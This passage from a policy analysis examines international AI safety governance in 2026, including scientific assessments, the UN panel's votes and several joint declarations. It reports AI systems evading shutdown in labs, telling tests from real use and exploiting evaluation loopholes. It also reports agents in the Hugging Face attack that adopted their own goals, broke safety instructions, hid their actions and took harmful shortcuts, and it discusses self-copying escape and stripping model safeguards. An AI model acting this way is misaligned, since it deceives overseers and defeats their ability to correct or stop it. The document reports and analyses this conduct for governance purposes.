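| Who comments on drafts | Governments' nominees, senior researchers, companies, civil society | Outside experts, if the panel consults them | Experts and governments |
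| Do governments approve the text? | No | No | Yes, the summary line by line |
| What happens to dissent | Footnotes or an appendix, under the first edition's rules | A general statement that members need not endorse every point | The IPCC records differing views on request |
| US government's position in 2026 | Declined to back it | Voted against appointing its members | Announced its withdrawal |

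### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, commissioned the report. Britain organised it and Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure. Each country at the summit could nominate an adviser, as could the UN. Bengio chose the writers and made the final decisions on the text. The advisers met to comment on drafts, and he was supposed to seek consensus among them. Any adviser who still disagreed with the near-final version could have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix, so a government could record an objection but could not remove text.

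Those rules covered the first report, which appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* kept their main features. Its writers had full discretion over the content, and the governments' nominees gave only technical feedback.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. They broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but it expressed less confidence in the tests that would reveal a change. It said models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes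 in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

The 2026 edition reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. A sceptical government could fairly point out that this is weaker than showing that the models would help. The evidence on hacking is more direct, because criminals and state-associated groups were already using AI tools in real attacks. Most of this evidence came from the AI companies' own security analyses.

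The report also acknowledged how little anyone can predict. It said that progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. It called the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people unprotected.

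Shared assessments can also go out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report's team published an update in October 2025 because it thought the field moved too fast for one report a year. Five months after the 2026 edition came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack did not meet the report's strict definition of loss of control, but it gave anyone reassured by the report's judgment about current systems reason to revisit that judgment.

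### Without American backing

The United States backed the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when it came out in February 2026. The list of 29 countries that nominated advisers is consistent with this, as it includes China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States.

The first edition of the report appeared nine days after Trump took office, so the American support for it had come from the previous administration. Backing the report commits a government to very little, because nominating an adviser does not mean endorsing the conclusions. The current administration still refused to back it, seven months before Trump called the danger a hoax.

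The refusal seems to have done little damage to the report itself. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write it, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed it. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat. The main loss was an official in Washington with a reason to read the drafts and explain them to colleagues. An American nominee might also have corrected mistakes using what CAISI, the US government's testing body, had learned from unreleased models.

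The network of AI institutes dropped "safety" from its name and kept the United States as a member. The report, by comparison, kept the word and narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, leaving out earlier subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. These cases are consistent with the idea that the US administration objects more to work that presents AI as dangerous than to technical work on AI, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

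### The votes on the UN panel

The UN panel has a broader remit than Bengio's report and a stronger claim to represent the world. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a body of 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one report a year, and can add short "thematic briefs" on particular issues. The panel may not prescribe policy or deal with military AI, which is an important part of the race between the United States and China.

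The Secretary-General had to hold an open call for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and recommend a list of members to the General Assembly, balanced by region and gender, with no more than two people of one nationality. More than 2,600 people applied. The members later elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel's *FAQ* states that the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

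The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution founding the AI panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, so the Trump administration let it through. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, American diplomats demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and were the only ones to vote against it. The United States therefore seems to have chosen not to oppose the AI panel.

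By February 2026 the United States had changed its approach. It asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the artificial intelligence panel's 40 members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

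The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the panel went well beyond what the UN was set up to do. Newsday quotes her as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. That objection would be reasonable if the panel were a regulator, but it has no authority over AI. She also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. That criticism is harder to dismiss, since the Secretary-General's office drew up the list and the General Assembly voted on it as a whole.

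The limit of two members per country may also seem unfair to a government whose companies lead the field. Americans hold 5 per cent of the seats, while the panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. But American industry is better represented than that share of seats suggests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies.

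The United States voted against the panel before it had published anything, so the vote was not a judgment on its science. The US objected to the UN doing the work at all, and better evidence or more careful wording could not have resolved that objection.

### Geneva, July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The panel (2026) found that the gap between AI's growing capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It warned that AI could let novices do harm in fields such as biotechnology and hacking. It also found that there are no reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

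The members who agreed to this "broad consensus" included two Americans, two Chinese experts and a Russian. They served as individuals, so their agreement does not commit their governments. Still, it is some evidence that the US government's dispute with most other governments does not extend to these countries' scientists.

The report was due to be presented at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that the same resolution created. The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners use the Dialogue to compare approaches to AI, but it cannot make rules. Under the resolution, the two co-chairs write a summary of each session, so there was no negotiated text in Geneva for the United States to block or refuse to sign.

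In New York in 2027, the co-chairs are supposed to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may also reconsider the terms on which the panel and the Dialogue continue. The United States has only one vote in the Assembly, and the panel's named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private American foundation. To close the panel, the United States would probably need to persuade other governments.

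At the launch of the preliminary report, António Guterres told governments not to wait, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). But the panel did not identify which members disagreed on which points, which a sceptical government would want to know. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for covering differences with a single statement that no member had to endorse every point. They also asked why the report gave so much more attention to catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and noted that this matched the research interests of some prominent members.

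This is a serious weakness in a body whose job includes documenting disagreement. Britain had anticipated the problem, and in February its representative asked the members to agree on and publish a procedure for handling differences of opinion.

### The brief on misaligned agents

On 21 September 2026, the day before Trump spoke at the General Assembly, the panel published its first thematic brief, which examined the Hugging Face incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions researchers had long named for loss of control had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

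Misalignment here means that a system's actions consistently work towards a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes this from an ordinary mistake, which developers can often fix by making the system more competent. More competence can make misalignment worse, because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal.

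The panel's immediate conclusion about the incident was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious conclusion was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards that work today may therefore fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. Stopping these agents did not prove that people could keep control of more capable ones.

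In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argued that no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is a case for sharing incident reports across borders. The panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but recommended none of them. It did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

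The UN's AI panel was more open about disagreement this time. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, quote a passage acknowledging that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely. They still object to describing the behavior of OpenAI's system as misalignment, which they argue shifts the blame from the company to the machine when the law could simply hold the company liable. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so the agents took harmful shortcuts.

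Their account explains the July attack well, and a government that thinks AI takeover is a hoax could accept it. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI on much the same basis. But the account doesn't remove the panel's worry, because if harmful shortcuts follow so naturally from a fixed goal and weak rules, more capable agents will find more of them. The brief also raised problems with relying on liability, including how to prove causation and what to do about losses too large for one company to pay.

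Readers should be careful about treating the UN panel's work and Bengio's report as independent confirmations, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio leads the report and co-leads the panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 report. This overlap is natural in a small field, but a suspicious government could easily argue that the same circle of people keeps agreeing with itself.

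### What line-by-line approval would change

The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN's AI panel with the IPCC. The two bodies differ most in the role of governments. When IPCC scientists finish a report, government delegates meet to approve its summary for policymakers one line at a time, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. The process is slow and can produce very cautious wording, but a government that has approved the summary cannot easily claim that foreigners imposed it.

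The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council to encourage political buy-in. The council could amend the panel's reports and approve the final text, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. If governments had held the council's seats, this rule would have prevented the United States from blocking a report alone. But it would have secured buy-in only from the governments that voted for the report, which did not need persuading.

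Under the IPCC's consensus rule, American delegates could have spent days contesting each sentence about loss of control. The panel would also have been slower. It published the brief two months after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, while the IPCC takes years over a major assessment. After a delay that long, a summary about AI could easily describe systems that nobody still uses.

The IPCC's history also suggests that approving a report does not necessarily commit a government to its findings. In October 2018 the first Trump administration joined the consensus on the summary of a report about 1.5°C of warming, but said this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the same report. In January 2026 the second Trump administration announced that it was leaving the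 IPCC.

The climate panel attaches defined levels of confidence to its main findings, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the AI panel do something similar. This would help regardless of what governments decide about approval. Nobody can give a credible probability of human extinction, but the panel could say how confident it is that training produces misaligned goals, or that current monitoring would catch them.

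### Can shared science change a government's mind?

The ozone layer is probably the best historical case for optimism. Britain resisted deep cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before 1987. Over the next two years, international scientists reported that ozone was thinning over northern countries as well as Antarctica, and in March 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government hosted a conference to press for faster action. The science clearly mattered, but Thatcher had also trained as a chemist, and manufacturers were by then developing substitutes, which made it cheaper to act on the evidence.

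The climate record is less encouraging. In 2001 George W. Bush's White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's conclusions. The academy largely agreed with them, and Bush acknowledged in a speech that human activity was responsible for much of the increase in greenhouse gases. He accepted a good deal of the science, partly because it came from an American institution, but in the same speech he still called the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time, fatally flawed.

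In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 report, Bengio said he becomes more optimistic about cooperation as evidence of the risks builds up. He said countries would want their rivals to follow rules, as they had with nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because neither Washington nor Moscow doubted the danger of nuclear weapons, while some of the dispute over AI is about whether the danger exists. No assessment has yet reported evidence as convincing as a nuclear test.

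There is little sign so far that either assessment has influenced the Trump administration. The day after the panel published its brief, Trump mocked the idea that AI could kill everyone. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, pointed out that even Xi Jinping's position differed from Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is." Trump accepted some guardrails in November, but the elections and his diplomacy with China explain that better than a UN document does.

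Shared science may have more effect on everyone else. It gives governments without their own frontier companies an account of the evidence that those companies didn't write, although it still relies heavily on what developers choose to publish. It also gives American legislators and officials something to cite if they disagree with the president. Like Bush, they may prefer an American source, such as the Super Intelligence Force's coming report on AI's risks. If that report draws on either international assessment, it would be the first good evidence that the science is reaching this administration.

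## Joint declarations, with and without the United States

Scientists can publish an assessment that a government dislikes, but a joint declaration needs governments' signatures. When one government objects to a draft, diplomats can soften the wording until that government will sign, or keep the wording and proceed without that government. The hosts of the AI summits from 2023 to early 2026 mostly looked for wording that nearly everyone could accept. In autumn 2026, other governments twice published more demanding texts without the United States.

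None of these texts is a treaty, and a government that ignores one risks little more than embarrassment. But officials can cite a declaration when they ask for money or legislation, and it can start work that continues after the meeting, as when the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

| Text | Wording on severe harm or safety | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No leading AI power |
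| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | "severe risks" from help with weapons and from evading human oversight | China |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | "Trust and Safety", with no mention of catastrophe | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | Neither the United States nor China |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | "serious risks to safety and security" | United States, China, United Kingdom, France |
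| Paris Call, November 2026 | Misuse for hacking and weapons, and "loss of control" | United States, China |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit, at Bletchley Park, produced the starkest description of the danger. In its declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The phrase covers both misuse and systems that act against their operators' intent. China and the United States, then under President Biden, both signed the declaration.

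A sceptical government could sign the declaration honestly, because it referred only to a potential for harm. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, acknowledged at the summit that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would play out, according to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*. France seems to have been one of the sceptics. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, noted that France had signed declarations about grave threats to humanity while playing those threats down. France had also almost sunk the EU's AI Act by trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful systems.

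France was sceptical of the danger from AI early on, and its signature in 2023 did not show that it had come to believe in it. By late 2026, however, it was convening the Security Council on frontier AI and asking others to sign a text about loss of control.

Six months after Bletchley, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement in Seoul. They recognised "severe risks" if a model could meaningfully help people outside government make chemical or biological weapons, and similar risks if a model could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The United States signed, and the most important hold-out was China, which had taken part in the meeting.

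In Seoul, sixteen developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu, also agreed to publish their own safety frameworks. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists improving companies' safety frameworks as one of the original aims of the summits. The developers would set their own risk thresholds, which made the agreement easier to accept, but they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

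The Paris summit of February 2025 had a much wider agenda. The English text of its statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, begins with the public interest, the digital divide between countries and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Safety comes up in the fifth paragraph. According to a French copy on the Gendarmerie nationale's website, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for strengthening cooperation on AI safety and agreed that trust and safety had to advance if societies were to benefit from AI. They did not repeat Bletchley's warning about catastrophe.

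The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that 58 countries agreed to the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. Vance's speech, in which he warned about excessive regulation, is probably the best guide to American thinking. The references to sustainable development must have made the statement less acceptable to the United States, which told the UN General Assembly the next month that it "rejects and denounces" the Sustainable Development Goals.

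Britain said it was acting in its national interest and complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that this position could show a willingness to defend what the Bletchley summit had begun. On that reading, Britain found the statement too weak, while the United States found it too restrictive. This is generous, since refusing alongside the Americans also suited a government that wanted good relations with a new president. But Britain kept funding its testing institute and the secretariat of Bengio's report, which is better evidence of its intentions than its refusal to sign.

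The Paris statement shows that leaving out catastrophic risk is not enough to win over a government that dislikes the rest of the text. India, which hosted the next summit, had more success with the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed, including the United States and China. The declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relied on voluntary measures. The United States endorsed it within days of Kratsios telling the same summit that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The two positions did not really conflict, because endorsing the declaration did not involve accepting such governance.

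Few developers would object to the New Delhi text's goal of secure, trustworthy and robust AI. The text shows that the United States will still sign a statement about AI with a hundred other delegations present, and it may have kept some officials talking. However, it contains nothing a minister could cite when asking an American company to submit an unreleased model for testing.

The Trump administration was only partly responsible for this softening. The French and Indian hosts wanted to discuss development, jobs and access to technology, which many countries outside the richest group consider more urgent than the behaviour of frontier models. The declarations would probably have lost much of their language about catastrophe even if the United States had wanted to keep it.

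### The Call for Control

The next important text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, came from outside the summits. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026, the day before Trump spoke at the UN General Assembly.

Reports conflict on who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), particularly on whether France did. It lists 22 signatories from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. France is not listed. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, which may have led some people to assume that every EU country had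 joined. Other leaders can still add their names.

This group is broad but includes hardly any of the countries with leading developers. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Neither did Japan or South Korea, so only four of the nine countries in the network of AI testing institutes signed, along with the Commission.

The Call describes the danger more mildly than the Bletchley Declaration did. It warns of "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", whereas the United States and China had accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023. It does mention cases since then of AI systems getting round safeguards and entering real-world systems without permission. As The Straits Times points out, it does not ask for a slowdown, although several heads of AI companies had done so earlier that month. The Call is stronger than earlier declarations because of its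 three demands.

The first demand is that companies develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. Most summit texts only encouraged testing. But the signatories addressed this demand to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. Only a law can do that, and the US Congress is the legislature best placed to pass one.

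Testing before deployment would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own tests. The demand for such testing suits misuse better, because most people who want a model's help with a weapon can't use the model until it is deployed.

The second demand is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The call for wider access probably helped attract signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which have no frontier developers but will be affected by the systems that others build.

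Australia had a reason to care about shared incident reports. Anthony Albanese's name was on the Call two days before he disclosed the Medicare breach. But the Call does not specify what makes an incident serious, who has to report it or how quickly. If each government decides these things for itself, governments may be slowest to share the incidents that embarrass them most.

### An institution that meets when a threshold is crossed

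The third and most ambitious demand is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that people agree in advance to treat as dangerous. For example, a model might be able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, or to copy itself to outside computers and keep running there.

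An institution could write standards without American help, although American experts would improve them, and any country could then use the standards in its own law. To verify that developers do what they are supposed to do, the institution would need access to models, records or data centres, many of which are in the United States. Without the US government's consent, it could check only developers in other countries and American ones that volunteered.

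Calling a meeting takes only an invitation, but somebody first has to know that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer will usually find out first, and if it keeps the model for internal use, nobody outside may find out at all. The institution would therefore depend on the reporting that the signatories request in their second demand. The meeting would also be less useful if the government with authority over the developer did not attend.

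A threshold for calling heads of government to an emergency meeting would also need much more consistent measurement than the testing institutes managed in their first joint exercise. But if governments agreed on thresholds early, they would not have to argue during a crisis about whether it was one.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A few days earlier he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality. His support matters because his office would probably have to prepare any proposal. The General Assembly could then create a body by majority vote, which is how it appointed the members of its scientific panel over American objections.

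However, the signatories only asked UN members to explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they did not specify thresholds, establish an agency or make testing compulsory, so governments would still have to negotiate all of this. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed that week's calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions, given the urgency.

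### The Security Council and Canada's board

Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council heard from Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the executives as pleading with the UN to regulate the technology they were designing. Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Bengio argued for international cooperation.

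The Security Council is the one UN body whose decisions can bind every member state. It is also where a dissenting United States has the most power, because it can veto any resolution, as can China, Russia, Britain and France. A briefing does not need a vote, so France could put the warnings on the record without American agreement. Altman and Amodei also told the Council on the record that the world needed rules, so it would have been hard for their companies to refuse when France asked them to sign a list of commitments seven weeks later.

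Canada was meanwhile promoting its own proposal for a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney had discussed it with other leaders, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, then met his foreign counterparts. In *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, Karadeglija (2026) reports that Solomon said Canada was "absolutely advocating" for regulation with its partners. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he talked about domestic legislation and the $150 million it was putting into Bengio's work on safer AI.

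The board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, created that body in 2009 after the banking crisis. It is not based on a treaty and cannot compel anyone to follow its standards. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on the standards there, put them into national law themselves and review each other's progress. If Carney has something similar in mind, it could suit an American government that insists on writing its own laws, since Congress or American agencies would still make the rules.

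The Financial Stability Board works largely because the countries with the biggest banks belong to it. A similar board for AI would lack that advantage without the United States and China. Carney seems to know this. Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* quotes him as saying "we must join forces" and naming the United States, China, France and Canada as the countries at the forefront. He was standing next to Emmanuel Macron, the French president, which may explain why he listed France and Canada alongside the two superpowers.

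### Who signed the Paris Call

Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November, some in Paris and some by video. The meeting took place six days after the American midterm elections and the day after Trump's CBS interview.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in Macron's meeting on frontier AI risk. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a Paraguayan report based on the French presidency's communiqué, lists him alongside leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Bessent did not sign the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, but the administration had sent one of its most senior members less than two months after the US president called frontier AI risk a hoax.

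Nine governments have very likely signed the Paris declaration, though the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also counts six. But the Canadian list is marked as still being updated, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also includes Japan.

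Nine companies appear on both lists:

- Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States
- Black Forest Labs from Germany
- Cohere from Canada
- Domyn from Italy
- Mistral AI from France
- Synthesia from Britain

Canada's list also has Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and four civil-society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero.

The two versions also differ by one word. In the Dutch text, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, has the same wording, but the Canadian text leaves out "verification". Canada published its version slightly earlier that day, so it may have used an older draft. Adding the word late would be significant, because verification means checking whether promises are kept.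 Five of the nine governments had already asked for verification by signing the Call for Control.

NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone". "Everyone" cannot include Bessent. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was supportive but cautious. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), she emphasised technical exchanges on risk assessment and said that states could monitor models in different ways.

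### What the signatories agreed to do

The Paris Call covers evaluation, responsibility and alerts. The signatories "commit" to some actions but only "recognize" the value of others, and the choice of verb is a good guide to how much they conceded.

Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on misuse, including hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods, benchmarks and results. People could then compare two companies' models without relying on each company's own way of describing them.

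The signatories want to use the network of testing institutes for some of this work, and the United States belongs to that network. American officials may therefore influence how the signatories carry out a declaration that the United States did not sign. They could help, since CAISI has more experience with unreleased models than almost anyone, but they could also slow the work down. The work proposed in the Paris Call also goes well beyond what the network has produced so far, since its first guide covered only automated tests.

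Developers made two fairly concrete promises on responsibility. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build mechanisms to shut down models, "including during training and internal use". That phrase addresses the gap in the Call for Control because it covers models before release.

However, the promise applies only to operations within the developer's control. If an agent had copied itself to computers somewhere else, the developer could switch off everything on its own servers and keep its word while the copy kept running. People who worry about loss of control fear this situation most. This limit is no reason to reject the promise, because a company has to be able to stop its own systems before it can do anything about the rest, and a quick shutdown might prevent an escape.

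Developers were more guarded about outside testing. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already lets CAISI or its British counterpart test its models could argue that it has nothing new to do, and one that allows no outside testing could argue that none is appropriate.

The participants also committed to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards set or recognised by the competent national authorities. For American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that means the US government, which has preferred voluntary commitments. The pledge could therefore require very little of them, unless other countries' standards also apply when they sell there.

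The signatories made no commitments on open models. They acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration" (editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing requests), but they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety. Mistral and Hugging Face depend on such models, so they might not have signed a declaration with stricter wording.

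Clement Delangue of Hugging Face had warned the Security Council against fear-based narratives, but he signed a text that mentions loss of control. The text also gave his company the openness about incidents that he had asked for, and favorable language about open models. Anthropic, whose chief executive fears for humanity as a whole, signed the same text. Stix and Maas recommended this kind of agreement, in which people support the same measures without settling which danger matters most.

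Macron presented sharing alerts as one of his three priorities, but it is the vaguest part of the declaration. The participants are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details go no further than recognising the value of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline for reporting, so OpenAI could take about a month to tell a government about a breach, as it did with Australia, without clearly breaking its commitment. Governments were firmer about whistleblowers, committing to offer confidential channels through which company employees can report serious risks without retaliation.

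In the Paris Call, nine governments also recognised that their laws need to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The Call does not settle this question itself, and neither did Kratsios when he argued from sovereignty.

### Does it bind anyone?

The Élysée announced in *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) that the meeting had produced commitments to "concrete actions". Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the communiqué. The French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

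Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made the same criticism. Asked by Global News about the industry's voluntary standards, he suggested talking to the families in Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without alerting the police. Martin-Bariteau said that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before," though he had no objection to anything in the declaration itself.

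The best argument for declarations without the United States is that companies can make promises directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Paris. Most declarations bind governments to try to influence companies, and governments without frontier developers have little influence. Developers can decide whom to let into their offices and whether to build a shutdown mechanism without Trump's agreement. This gives a coalition without the United States a way to reach American models even if the American government does not take part.

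The French presidency called the Paris Call the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. This is a bit generous, since the companies that signed in Seoul in 2024 had made a more drastic promise, to stop if they could not control the risk. The Paris Call was new in having companies and governments sign one text, in which companies owe governments disclosure and governments owe companies clear rules on liability.

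A public promise can also have unintended legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when firms broke their own privacy policies. If OpenAI said publicly that it could shut down its models and this proved false, the commission might have a case. But it would have to choose to bring one, and phrases such as "as appropriate" would give the company's lawyers ample grounds to contest it.

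The absences weaken this reply. BetaKit notes that Google and Meta did not sign in Paris. Neither did xAI or any Chinese company. All three American companies had made the Seoul commitments, so they do not object to voluntary promises in principle. The Paris list is confusing when compared with the accord that companies signed at the White House in September. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, Microsoft did the reverse, and only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

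This pattern does not suggest that the White House ordered companies to stay away from Paris, since two of its own signatories went ahead and there is no sign so far that it punished them. But companies that sign voluntarily can also withdraw. If keeping its word meant delaying a valuable model while Google and xAI released theirs, OpenAI would be tempted to break it, as any competitor would. Company signatures are quite a good way around an indifferent government, but they would be much less useful against a hostile one. The government has coerced Anthropic before, and it could presumably tell American companies to stop sharing test results abroad.

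The Paris Call is not legally binding, as its critics say, but neither is any other text in this series, including the New Delhi Declaration, which Washington signed. The New Delhi Declaration has American support but contains almost no commitments that a company could fail to meet. Although the Paris Call lacks that support, its commitments are specific enough that by next summer a journalist or a parliament can ask whether the public repository exists, whether each developer has a working shutdown mechanism and whether any outsider has tested it.

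### Britain's G20

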